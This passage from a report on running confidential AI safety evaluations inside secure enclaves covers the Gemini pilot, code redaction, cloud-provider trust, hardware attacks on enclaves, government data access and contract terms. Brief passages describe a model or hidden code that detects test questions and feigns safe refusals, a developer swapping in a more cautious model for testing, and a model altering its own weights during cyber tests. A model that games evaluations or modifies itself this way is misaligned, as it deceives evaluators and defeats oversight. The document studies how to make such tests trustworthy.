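AVERI used reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons, the consortium behind MedPerf. No model had ever processed them. Trask and colleagues report that these prompts covered cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm, violent crime, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The suppliers had written them under non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons had not shared them widely even within the working group that defined the hazards. Singapore's institute brought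 its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful specifically in Singapore.

Both tests ran in enclaves on Google Cloud. AVERI's used one H100, attached to a machine whose Intel processor encrypted the memory.

Google was risking a commercial asset, but not its most valuable one. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* dates a preview of the model to June 2025, Google's *Gemini 2.5* classes models of Flash size and below as the smaller ones in the series, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) shows that a successor existed by March 2026. The organisers' description of the model as "frontier-class" is therefore generous, but Google's willingness to put it in the enclave is much better evidence of trust than the use of GPT-2 was.

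### From mock versions to a result

Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The algorithm owner and the data holder agree to run a test. The algorithm owner prepares the model's weights and the code that runs the model. The data holder prepares the questions and the code that evaluates the answers.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
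3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation and checks that it is running the expected software.
4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its asset for the other to practise on. For an ordinary language model, it is often enough to name a standard interface that takes in prompts and returns text.
5. Each side uploads its real asset and its code, which may have some parts blacked out.
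6. Each side reads the visible parts of the other's code and approves or refuses it.
7. If both approve, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever parties they chose when they submitted it. The enclave then shuts down.

The side that can switch off the enclave could stop a test it expected to do badly on, though it could not see the result first. If neither side trusted the other with this power, a third party would have to start the enclave.

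The real assets are already in the enclave at step 5, before either side has approved the other's code. In Fortanix's procedure, by contrast, the records stay encrypted and the key store releases the key only to an approved program. PySyft's users therefore depend more on the software inside the enclave to refuse code that lacks both approvals and to contain the code it runs. According to GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), PySyft versions up to 0.9.5 ran approved code without isolating it from the rest of the server, so a malicious line that a reviewer missed could put everything on the server at risk. The Gemini test used a later version, 0.10.

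### Approving code with parts blacked out

*In Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance* points out that attestation is difficult when the program is private, because the other side cannot compute the expected fingerprint from the code. In a double-blind test, both sides' programs can be private.

Trask and colleagues get around this by breaking the code down into small operations. A language model mostly multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, and these operations are not proprietary. The secret is which operations the model uses, in what order, and on tables of what size. The algorithm owner can therefore black out the secret lines, provided that every function those lines call is on an agreed list. A tool called syft-restrict checks this and confirms it to the other side.

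The list contains functions from PyTorch or JAX, open-source libraries for building models. It leaves out any function that could open a network connection or write data somewhere from which it might leave the enclave. For example, the evaluator might be able to read the lines that turn a prompt into numbers and the lines that turn numbers back into text. The lines between them are hidden, with a note confirming that they only multiply, add and rescale. The evaluator cannot tell how many layers the model has, but knows that the hidden lines cannot send the prompts to Google. The evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way.

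DataSHIELD also relied on a list of permitted functions, and Huth and colleagues combined some of them to recover hidden records. The redaction scheme is less exposed to this problem, because no combination of sums and products can open a network connection. But the hidden lines still affect the result, so a dishonest algorithm owner could use them to hide the questions in a result it was due to receive. The two sides can prevent this by sending the result only to the evaluator. OpenMined says Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses in the Gemini tests.

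The list also does not show that the model is behaving normally. Using only functions on the list, hidden arithmetic could detect a question about nerve gas and push the model towards a refusal, much as Volkswagen's software detected the emissions test. The algorithm owner could also train this behaviour into the weights, which the evaluator cannot inspect either.

### What AVERI had to accept

The Gemini test did not fully use the redaction scheme. Gemini depends on Google's own functions as well as open-source ones, and the team decided that rewriting the model's code to avoid Google's functions would take too much engineering. Some of the code was therefore neither open to inspection nor covered by the list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.

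Some of the code handling the prompts was Google's and had not been inspected, so AVERI had to rely on the rest of the software to keep the prompts inside the enclave, and on Google's good faith. This was a sensible compromise, since the usual alternative is to send the prompts through Google's API. But Trask and colleagues describe the method as giving "cryptographic guarantees" that the model owner does not receive the prompts, which is too strong a claim for a run in which the owner's uninspected code handled them.

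The operating system inside the enclave had a different weakness. Its source code was open, the expected fingerprints were public, and outsiders had validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so outsiders cannot reproduce it exactly. AVERI could confirm that the enclave was running a published version, but could not rebuild that version to prove it came from the published source.

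The test also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation, so AVERI had to trust the company whose model it was testing more than it otherwise would have.

Trask and colleagues disclose all three limits and plan to work on the inspection problem and the system's security. However, they all belong to the organisations that ran the tests, so their paper is a participants' account.

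### Full responses and no published scores

The paper does not report Gemini's scores, how many prompts AVERI or Singapore's institute used, or how often the model gave a dangerous answer. It is therefore evidence that such a test can be run, but not of how safe Gemini is.

It is also inconsistent about what left the enclave. Its diagram shows only aggregate results going to the evaluator, but the text says that AVERI decrypted the model's outputs and that its staff evaluated them, so they must have read the full responses. In the normal AILuminate procedure, according to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, specialised AI models rather than staff judge whether each response breaks the guidelines.

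As with a clean team, people who read the responses can notice problems that a scoring program would miss, such as a refusal that still gave away something useful. But far more information leaves the enclave. A thousand responses of 2,000 characters each, at eight bits per character, contain 16 million bits, while a report of 20 four-digit figures contains 266. A limit on the report's size could not rule out a hidden message in that much text.

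This probably mattered little to Google, because its customers can already read as many of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers as they pay for. It would matter much more to state A if the model were unreleased. State B could use the responses to train its own model. And if the test included questions about biological weapons and the model answered them well, B would have the answers.

The two states could instead put an AI judge in the enclave, release only the score and leave disputed answers to a clean team. Both would then have to trust the judge on all the other answers.

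### Agreements take longer than computing

Trask and colleagues conclude that the time people spend on legal agreements and code review has replaced computing overhead as the main obstacle to double-blind tests. The 28-minute pilot supports this, although they give no timings for the legal work or the code review in 2026. Their figure for the overhead, a loss of less than 5%, comes from NVIDIA, not their own measurements.

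*Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, by a designer who led work on an earlier OpenMined platform, reaches a similar conclusion. Between 2021 and 2023, the designer held interviews and workshops with AI companies, campaign groups, policy advisers and academics. Participants were interested in enclaves but struggled to interpret the security guarantees and to agree on how to enforce their rules. The designer sketched software to help, including a page where each organisation could vote on a proposed computation and a simplified view for people who do not read code.

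Both accounts come from people connected with OpenMined, but the conclusion fits what BeeKeeperAI said about slow approvals at hospitals. It is less certain for large AI models. One pilot used five rows of data and the other used a small model, so computing was bound to be a minor part of the work.

Repeated tests should need less negotiation. If a second evaluator uses the same enclave software and the same code for running the model, it can build on the first evaluator's review. Singapore's institute may have benefited from AVERI's earlier work in this way, but the published accounts do not cover this.

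Trask and colleagues hope that standard checks will eventually make the process as simple as looking for the padlock icon in a browser. Such an icon could show both sides that the fingerprint matched, but somebody would still have to decide whether the approved program was acceptable. Browsers also rely on a shared list of organisations trusted to issue certificates, and two rival states might not be able to agree on one.

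### Larger models and more intrusive tests

AVERI and Singapore's institute saw only Gemini's outputs. Some problems are easier to find by looking inside a model as it runs. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes such a test, conducted in an enclave earlier in 2026. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 chips. It used vllm-lens, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute that records the numbers a model computes at each layer.

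The enclave made this work 33–38% slower, several times the usual slowdown. To produce one token, the main processor has to send the graphics chips hundreds of instructions. Software normally records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction, but vllm-lens has to disable this because its own code would not run during a replay. Each instruction then crosses the link between the processors separately, and the enclave encrypts that link, which makes each crossing take a little longer.

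McCann-Sayles and Verma give one set of timings that separates the causes:

| | Without enclave | With enclave | Added by enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Recording off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Recording off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

The percentages understate how slow the inspection is. Inspection inside an enclave took almost five times as long as normal running outside one, although most of the slowdown came from turning off the recording and would have happened without an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that the tool could keep the recording for layers that nobody is inspecting.

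They work on Tinfoil, the enclave service that Pour Demain used, so they have an interest in showing that it can handle large models. Since GLM-5.1 is open, the test is also weak evidence of whether a company would trust the service with secret weights. A model's internal numbers would reveal much more about it than a score does, so Pour Demain's design restricts and monitors what the auditor can export.

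McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of a model's weights can be highly sensitive. The published description of the Gemini test gives a clue to the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The type of H100 that AVERI used has 80 gigabytes of memory. If the whole model fitted on one H100 at 16 bits per parameter, it has fewer than 40 billion parameters. State A could avoid giving such clues by using a larger machine than its model needed.

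Trask and colleagues want to move on to clusters of enclaves because leading models now exceed a trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes, which alone would fill the memory of 25 H100s. They also plan to add a way of running code that hides the model's architecture, a feature missing in 2024.

Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind tests to be particularly important for cybersecurity. Many such tests require the model to take actions, such as running programs, editing files or attacking a practice network. A short list of arithmetic functions would not allow this, so the evaluator's code would need more powerful functions, and the algorithm owner would find it harder to confirm that those functions were harmless.

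Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave might help contain a model in these tests. If the model altered its own weights or the software around it, the fingerprint would stop matching and the enclave would halt. But the system takes its fingerprints as the software loads, so detecting a later change would require continued checks.

### Government involvement

In March 2026, five months before Google's announcement, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed a research agreement with OpenMined. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says CAISI and OpenMined will use PySyft to study tests in which the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential, including for reasons of national security.

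The agreement is modest. It will inform voluntary standards and best practices, but it does not name a model or require any developer to take part. The announcement's examples of what to measure are effects on the workforce and productivity, not a model's ability to help with weapons. Still, the agreement means official bodies in the United States, Britain and Singapore have all worked with the same software, which could make it easier for them to agree on a common procedure.

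Of all these projects, Singapore's test comes closest to an interstate evaluation. A national institute tested a foreign company's proprietary model and kept its prompts secret. But Google volunteered, Singapore and the United States are on good terms, and the institute was willing to use Google's cloud. If Google had misused the prompts, Singapore would have lost some replaceable questions about harmful content, whereas State B would risk exposing what it knows about biological weapons.

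### Whether the questions were any good

A test can be secret and still measure safety poorly. MLCommons warns that a model may do well on its benchmark without being safe, because a good result means only that the test found no critical weakness. It also notes that the benchmark leaves out several important hazards, that experts made up the prompts, and that results can vary a good deal with the choice of prompts.

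If a model gives ten dangerous answers to 200 prompts, its failure rate is 5%. With so few prompts, the rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. Someone who sees only the 5% cannot tell whether it came from 200 prompts or 20,000.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a proposal published by Canada's industry department (ISED), lists the minimum an evaluator should disclose: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and statistical uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. An evaluator could publish all of this without revealing any test questions. ISED also recognises that too much detail can do harm, for example by exposing ways to get round a model's safeguards.

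The Gemini paper covers only part of that list. It names the model, the hazards and the organisations involved, but not the model's settings, the number of prompts or the uncertainty. These omissions are forgivable in a paper about a method, but readers could not judge an evaluator's score published with as little information.

### Whether customers get the same model

The enclave can help to show which model was tested, but somebody still has to check that it is the same as the one in public use. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that one benefit for auditors is knowing that the weights are correct. But an auditor can confirm this only by comparing a fingerprint from the test with a fingerprint of the weights in public use. Without that comparison, Google could have supplied a more cautious version of Gemini for the test. Nothing suggests that it did, and it would have gained little because no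 scores were published.

Evaluators could put some ordinary questions to both the enclave and the public service and compare the answers. This would catch a careless substitution, but not a version that differed only on questions about weapons. Putting the secret questions to the public service would be a better check, but it would reveal them to Google.

The public service may behave differently from the model tested in the enclave, even if the weights are identical. Companies often add filters that block dangerous requests or answers, so a model that fails in the enclave may be safer in public use. A model that passes may become less safe when a customer connects it to other tools. The evaluator and the algorithm owner have to agree whether they are testing the model alone or the whole product.

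Enclaves might also help an evaluator check whether the model a company offers to the public is the one that was tested. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI was testing private inference in November 2026 and that Anthropic had published a paper on it. Under private inference, a company runs its public service in enclaves, so customers can check which code will handle their prompts before they send them. Public logs keep the attestations, so an auditor can look up what was running on a given day. If those attestations also included a fingerprint of the weights, an evaluator could compare it with the one from the test and notice when the company changed the model.

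## How far the cloud provider has to be trusted

In the Gemini test, Google owned the model and the computer it ran on, and Google's services signed and checked the attestation. Enclaves are meant to spare users from having to trust the company that runs the machine, but every cloud service leaves that company some power, and how much depends on which parts of the system it supplies.

### What the host could do if it wanted to

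The operator of an ordinary clean room can read the data but promises not to misuse them. AWS Clean Rooms encrypts stored data but has to decrypt them for an analysis. According to AWS, the service uses an AWS key for custom machine-learning models unless the customer supplies one, and a customer who supplies a key has to give the service permission to decrypt with it. The customer can withdraw this permission at any time, which stops further use but would not recover anything a dishonest operator had already copied.

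AWS offers a stricter option in which the companies agree on a secret key outside the service and encrypt their tables before uploading them, so AWS never holds the key. AWS suggests doing the encryption on the companies' own premises. The companies still need the clean room's rules to protect them from each other, because they share the key and either could read the other's encrypted table if it obtained a copy.

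In an enclave service, the provider should be unable to read the data even if it wants to. It still supplies much of what surrounds the enclave, as the providers' own documents show:

| | AWS Clean Rooms | AWS Nitro Enclaves | Azure confidential computing | Google Confidential Space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the provider's service read the data? | Yes, when it runs an analysis | Designed not to | Designed not to | Designed not to |
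| Who makes the hardware protection? | No enclave | AWS | Chip makers such as AMD | Chip makers such as Intel |
| Which provider software do users rely on? | The whole service | The hypervisor | Usually a "paravisor" inside the machine | Firmware, virtual security chip and operating system |
| Who checks the attestation? | No enclave | The user or a key service, against AWS's signature | Usually Microsoft | Google, or Intel if the user chooses |
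| Who can switch it off? | AWS | AWS | Microsoft | Google |

Better engineering cannot change the last row. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) points out that whoever controls the machine can always stop an enclave running on it.

AWS controls more of the attestation process than the other two enclave providers do. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* explains that the Nitro Hypervisor, the AWS software that divides a server among customers, produces the attestation, and AWS's own certificate authority signs it. No separate chip maker vouches for the enclave. However, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, AWS promises in its service terms that its operators have no access, and a third party has checked the design.

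Microsoft's staff and the host machine are outside Azure's trusted computing base, but some of Microsoft's software is not, although the company describes everything that Azure manages as outside it. One example is the paravisor, which, according to a technical post by Microsoft, runs inside the protected machine with more privilege than the customer's operating system. Customers can avoid it by using a specially adapted operating system. Microsoft also offers services that check the machine and release the decryption keys, so a customer who accepts all the convenient options depends on Microsoft at several points.

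Google Cloud lists Confidential Space's hypervisor, virtual security chip, firmware and attestation service as its own infrastructure, and its security overview leaves out attacks on Google Cloud itself. The overview mainly covers attacks by the customer running the program and by the other owners of the data. This suits two banks that distrust each other but both trust Google, though it is less suited to a test of Google's own model.

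### When the host owns the model

In theory, a cloud provider needs the chip manufacturer's help to break an enclave's secrecy, but in the Gemini test Google might have been able to do so without that help.

If Google had started the machine with an altered operating system that copied AVERI's prompts, Intel's processor would have reported the altered system's fingerprint correctly. But Google's attestation service could have ignored the mismatch and signed a statement that everything was in order, and AVERI would have sent its prompts. Google Cloud lets users check such statements offline, but this only confirms that Google issued them. Nothing suggests that Google did this. Still, a critic could fairly say that the arrangement defeats much of the purpose of an enclave, because the party with the strongest interest in the prompts also vouched for their safety.

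The usual reply is that Google would be foolish to risk its cloud business for a set of safety prompts, which are worth very little by comparison. Banks and hospitals pay for its cloud because they believe it keeps their secrets. Stealing the prompts would also require employees in several teams to cooperate and keep quiet, and outside auditors might notice.

*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for the part about employees. It reports a 100-person-day review of a Google service that handles AI requests from people's phones. Google paid for the review, and the reviewers work for NCC Group, a security company. They found that users had strong protection against malicious insiders, and that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposure "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". For instance, the system that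 authorises Google's servers could approve a modified server that sent copies of the requests elsewhere. The reviewers considered this power unavoidable because Google both designs and runs the AI chips.

That reassures someone worried about a rogue administrator reading their messages. It helps an evaluator less, because Google as a whole would benefit from a good score.

Using chips from a separate company is a better safeguard. Intel and NVIDIA made the chips in the Gemini test, so Google could not have built a back door into them, as it could with its own chips. Trask and colleagues add that the processor's closed firmware is the same for every customer, which makes it hard to target one evaluator with a back door. But the chip maker's independence is a much weaker safeguard when the evaluator learns of the chip's report only through Google.

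On balance, the reply is convincing for AVERI's prompts, which could be replaced. It would be less convincing for prompts valuable enough that the cloud provider would risk getting caught to obtain them.

### Taking the provider off the list

An evaluator can ask someone other than the cloud provider to check the attestation. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced in June 2026 that Intel Trust Authority was generally available as an independent verifier for Confidential Space. Intel's service checks the evidence from the processor, and the data holder's keys stay locked until it approves. This check would have caught the altered operating system in the example. Relying on the service adds little risk, because users already depend on Intel for the processor.

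*Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025), another NCC Group review that Google commissioned, reports a test of this arrangement with the encrypted data and their keys stored at AWS. Google ran the program, Intel checked the machine and AWS released the data. Three consultants spent 34 person-days on the review and found no major vulnerabilities. They concluded that the arrangement "eliminates the need to place implicit trust in Google".

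This goes a little too far, because Intel compares the machine's fingerprints with reference values that Google signs. If someone at Google listed an altered system as genuine, Intel's service would accept it. Pey and colleagues identify this threat themselves and suggest requiring several people to approve any change to the list. They also found that a data holder could easily omit a check from its access rules and so release its data to a debugging version of the system, which allows remote logins.

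Reproducible builds, which outsiders can repeat exactly, would remove the dependence on Google's list. An evaluator could leave the rebuilding to others because, as Trask and colleagues note, one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

Outsiders still can't reproduce Google's builds exactly, because the builds contain private signing keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that for a rebuild to match, every step has to be repeatable, including compiling the program, putting it in a container and packaging the container for the enclave. As an alternative, they suggest using analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source code, which is probably slower and more likely to miss something.

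Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a model's owner keeps its decryption key in the cloud provider's key service, the provider could bypass the access rules and decrypt the weights without touching the enclave. An owner can avoid this by running its own key server. It then has to withdraw access from old versions of the enclave when someone finds a flaw in them, or an attacker could start a flawed version and use it to request the key.

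A public log makes secret changes harder. Google logs the fingerprints of the programs in its phone service before they handle any requests, so it would be difficult to give one user a special version without leaving a trace. The log doesn't show what the programs do. When NCC Group published its report in November 2025, outside experts also could not yet inspect the attestations to confirm that the servers were running only programs in the log, although Google planned to allow this.

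Large customers can ask cloud providers for more transparency. Apple runs part of Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests from its devices, on Google's cloud. Lugani and Narjala report that the two companies developed open-source software for the host machines, which lets outsiders examine a layer that providers normally keep private. A government might have enough bargaining power to get similar terms, but a small non-profit like AVERI probably would not.

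Outside reviews give users a reason to believe that a particular version was well made at a particular time, but users still have to trust the same parties. Reviews also have limits that a reader of the summary may miss. Pey and colleagues did not test Intel's chip protections, and NCC Group's 2022 review of Confidential Space excluded attacks by people with physical access to the processor.

### People who can touch the machine

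None of these remedies protects the data from someone who can open the server. In autumn 2025, several university teams showed that a device fitted between a server's memory and its motherboard could extract secrets from enclaves. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of these attacks to a shared weakness in how current processors encrypt memory. Until the key changes, the same data stored in the same place produces the same encrypted bytes, so an attacker can study the patterns. Fixing this fully requires changing the processor's encryption hardware.

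Intel (2025) acknowledges that the stolen secrets can include the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key could forge an attestation for a computer with no protection, and a remote user could not tell. According to SecurityWeek, one of the attacks works against the latest Intel and AMD products and undermines attestation for NVIDIA's graphics chips. Trask and colleagues therefore overstate the protection when they say that a provider could not recover readable data even by physically inspecting the memory.

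Intel and AMD do not regard these attacks as breaches of their promises. Intel says its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against people with physical access and no protection against tampering by them, and it refers to a 2021 publication that set out these limits. It adds that a setting on its newer processors can help against one of the attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope. In December 2025, however, AMD released updates for a different flaw that required physical access, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls them an additional layer of defence.

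The security expert Bruce Schneier criticised the exclusion of physical access in a 2025 post on Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calling it "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The chip makers' documentation states the exclusion, but buyers are often promised more. For example, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide from the research organisation RAND, repeats one vendor's description of enclaves as "tamper-proof against physical access".

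The gap matters most for valuable models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite another RAND report that defines five levels of security for model weights. The top two levels are meant to withstand attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation states, and they require enclaves with protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD do not currently promise enough protection to meet that requirement.

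*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, explains the assumption behind the exclusion, which is that users distrust the cloud company as the operator of the software but trust it not to attack the chips in its own building. This makes some sense because an employee can misuse an administrator's password from home, whereas fitting a device to a server means getting past guards and cameras. *TEE Anchor* makes a similar point about guarded data centres and proposes that organisations formally vouch for their machines. Intel also advises users to find out who physically controls the computer, and says that owners can identify their machines during attestation.

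Proof of a machine's location protects well against a stranger who rents out a server from a garage. It would not have helped AVERI much, because proof that the machine was in a Google building would only have confirmed that Google had physical access to it.

Attacks on enclaves don't always require physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports a flaw that let a malicious host read an enclave's memory and forge attestations. AMD published guidance in April 2026 and has issued updates. The cloud provider has to install them, but Trask and colleagues note that the processor's attestation includes its firmware version, so a user can refuse to send data to a machine running old firmware.

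### Orders from governments

An honest cloud provider may still have to obey a government. Pey and colleagues list state pressure on a cloud company's staff and on the chip supply chain among the threats. Governments can also make lawful demands.

In 2013 US investigators obtained a warrant for e-mails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft fought it as far as the Supreme Court, and Congress settled the matter in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act. A provider subject to US jurisdiction must now hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores them. Investigators still need a warrant for the contents of an e-mail account, and the provider can challenge the demand in court.

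An enclave can limit what the provider is able to hand over. If the data's owner keeps the keys on its own server, the provider has only encrypted files, and the CLOUD Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt them. If the keys are in the provider's key service, an order could cover both the keys and the files. An ordinary clean room gives the least protection, because the provider already decrypts the data to do its job.

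A government might instead order the provider to weaken the system, for example by signing an altered operating system as genuine or giving government technicians access to a server. The law on such orders is less settled. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple objected, but the FBI got into the phone another way, and the case ended before a court ruled on the objections. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering new British users its strongest encryption for cloud back-ups, after newspapers reported that the UK government had secretly ordered it to provide access.

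For a test between states, the powers of intelligence agencies matter more than criminal warrants. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies require providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. In 2024 Congress extended this duty to other companies with access to the equipment that carries or stores communications. A Chinese provider would create the same problem in reverse, since China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

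European governments have argued for years about foreign governments' access to data held by cloud providers. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, partly because of section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and a replacement followed in 2023. EU members also disagreed over a planned security certificate for cloud services. France wanted the highest level to require immunity from foreign law, which would have excluded American companies, while other members feared losing access to the best services. A 2024 draft dropped the requirement.

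In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US authorities without French consent. He answered under oath that he could not, and added that it had never happened. His answer accurately described the company's legal position, but it was awkward for a business selling "sovereign" services to European governments.

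American companies have responded by separating their European operations. AWS has built a European Sovereign Cloud in Germany, with its own local companies and staff in the EU. This should make it harder for someone at the American parent to reach the data, although a US court might still decide that the parent controls the data.

AWS's clouds in Europe, China and the United States may share a root certificate for attestation, even though their data centres are separate. *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document*, in AWS's documentation for its European cloud, directs users to the same root certificate as the general documentation. That certificate lists its country as the United States. The documentation for China, where local companies operate the data centres, gives the same certificate and fingerprint. AWS may have copied these pages without adapting them, but if they are accurate, whoever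 controls the certificate's key can vouch for AWS enclaves in all three places.

Dividing the work among several companies also protects less against a government than against a dishonest company. In the arrangement that Pey and colleagues reviewed, Google, Intel and AWS would each have to fail or cooperate for a breach to occur, which makes it hard for any one of them to cheat alone. But all three are American, and the US government could approach each separately. Using a European cloud company would remove the American host, but that company would probably still buy its processors from Intel or AMD and its AI chips from NVIDIA.

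## Contracts, liability and penalties

If a cloud provider breaks its promises, or one company misuses another's data, the injured party can sue. The contracts it signed and public law determine what it can recover. A hospital that tests an outside algorithm may have one contract with the algorithm's owner and another with the cloud provider.

### What each side may do

Most of these contracts begin by limiting how the recipient may use the information. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US law on the privacy of health records, requires hospitals to have a business associate agreement with any outside company that handles identifiable patient records on their behalf. According to HHS, the US health department, the agreement must state the permitted uses and prohibit all others except those required by law.

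If the hospital removes names, telephone numbers, photographs and other direct identifiers, it can share the remaining records for research under a data use agreement, which has fewer required terms. *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, in the government's online copy of the rule (eCFR), requires the agreement to specify who may use the records and to forbid those users to identify or contact patients.

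Advertising clean rooms have similar bans. Google's *Ads Data Hub Policies* forbid advertisers to identify users or break down aggregate figures, so a differencing attack breaches the contract even if the software fails to stop it. AWS (2026) forbids customers to identify anyone from clean room results without the data owner's permission. It leaves other dealings between customers to their own separate terms "(if any)", so two companies could share an AWS clean room without having a contract with each other.

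The AWS customer agreement (2026) also bans reverse engineering, but only of AWS's own services and content. US trade-secret law treats reverse engineering as a lawful way to discover a secret, so an algorithm owner who wants to stop a hospital from reverse engineering its model has to put a ban in its own contract with the hospital, as MedPerf's designers proposed.

### Audits and breach notices

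AWS can ask customers for information to check that they are following its terms. Law360's *How Cos. Can Use Data Clean Rooms to Address Privacy* (2025), written by a law firm, advises companies to negotiate a right to audit the clean room provider's security. HIPAA goes further by requiring business associates to open their internal practices and records to HHS, which can investigate whether or not the hospital wants it to.

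A business associate must also tell the hospital about any use of the records that the contract does not allow. If unencrypted records leak, it must tell the hospital within 60 days of discovering the breach. A hospital that learns of repeated violations under a data use agreement must try to stop them. If it fails, it must stop sending data and report the problem to HHS, or it breaks the rules itself.

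But a company can report only the breaches it knows about. EscrowAI's ledger would be good evidence in court of which model ran on which records, but it would not record an employee photographing a screen or an attacker fitting a device to the server's memory.

### Who controls the results

The parties also need to agree on who owns the results and who may publish them. Law360 warns that leaving this until later could lead to disputes over trade secrets and copyright.

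Providers sometimes restrict publication too. Google does not let advertisers use Ads Data Hub to publish benchmarks of its advertising products. AWS allows benchmarks of its services, but a customer who runs one must give AWS all the information needed to repeat it. Taken literally, this would require an evaluator who tested one of Amazon's own hosted AI models on secret questions to give Amazon the questions. AWS probably wrote the clause with speed comparisons in mind, and an evaluator who noticed it could ask for an exception.

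### Deletion and termination

When a business associate agreement ends, the company must return or destroy the patient records if feasible. AWS used to promise that if one participant asked it to delete data from a clean room collaboration, it would delete every participant's data. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports in its *Change record* (2026) that AWS replaced this promise in July 2026. Withdrawing data now ends access to those data or removes them from intermediate tables. Under either version, results that a participant had already received could not be recalled.

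A promise to delete data is also hard to verify. In 2015 Facebook learned that an academic had broken its rules by passing its users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook obtained written assurances that the data had been deleted, but in 2018 newspapers reported that some still existed.

The usual penalty for breaking a provider's rules is losing the service. The only sanction in Google's policies for Ads Data Hub is suspension or termination. AWS can suspend a customer immediately for a serious breach or a security risk, and can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice.

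AWS can also end the agreement immediately to comply with a government's request. Customers normally have 30 days after termination to retrieve their content, but not when AWS terminates for this reason. If state B kept its encrypted test questions on AWS, it could lose access to them because of a request from the US government.

### Liability caps

AWS promises that its staff cannot read customers' data on its Nitro machines. Suppose someone at AWS nevertheless copied a model that had cost $50 million to train. AWS limits its liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, so a customer paying $3,000 a month could recover at most $36,000, less than 0.1% of the model's cost. It might recover less, because AWS also excludes lost profits and the value of the customer's content.

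The customer has to defend AWS against third-party claims about the customer's use of the service. Contracts cannot legally limit some kinds of liability, and large customers can often negotiate a higher cap.

Snowflake's (2024) clean room terms, which it has since replaced, were somewhat more generous. They capped liability for most data protection claims at twice the customer's spending on the clean room over 12 months, which would have been $72,000 in this example. They also stated that money alone would not make up for the disclosure of confidential information, so the injured party could also ask a court for an order, for example to stop the other side from using the information.

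These liability caps are understandable, since a provider charging $3,000 a month cannot insure every customer's most valuable secret. But they make the contract a much weaker deterrent than the provider's reputation. The algorithm owner and the data holder can agree to higher liability between themselves, but this helps only if the party that cheats can pay.

### CHAI's rules for EscrowAI

CHAI's rules for EscrowAI rely on the loss of a certificate, rather than damages, as the penalty. According to CHAI, the hospital must disclose, before a project starts, any financial interests, partnerships or affiliations that could affect the quality of its data. The developer must declare in writing any relationship with the hospital that could bias the result. An organisation that both supplies data and sells models must keep the two activities separate.

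Neither side may withhold adverse data or tie payment to a good result. If a developer offered a hospital $100,000 for access to its records and another $50,000 for a passing result, the hospital would have a reason to leave out difficult patients. Two states could adopt these rules almost unchanged.

The sanctions are weaker than the rules. If BeeKeeperAI fails to enforce the rules on conflicts of interest, CHAI can send it a written warning, then suspend its certification for three months, and finally remove it from the programme for at least a year. All three sanctions apply to BeeKeeperAI, and CHAI lists no penalty for a hospital that hides bad results.

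BeeKeeperAI could refuse to work with such a hospital, but it needs hospitals to supply data. One of them, Mount Sinai, has been an investor since an early funding round, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*.

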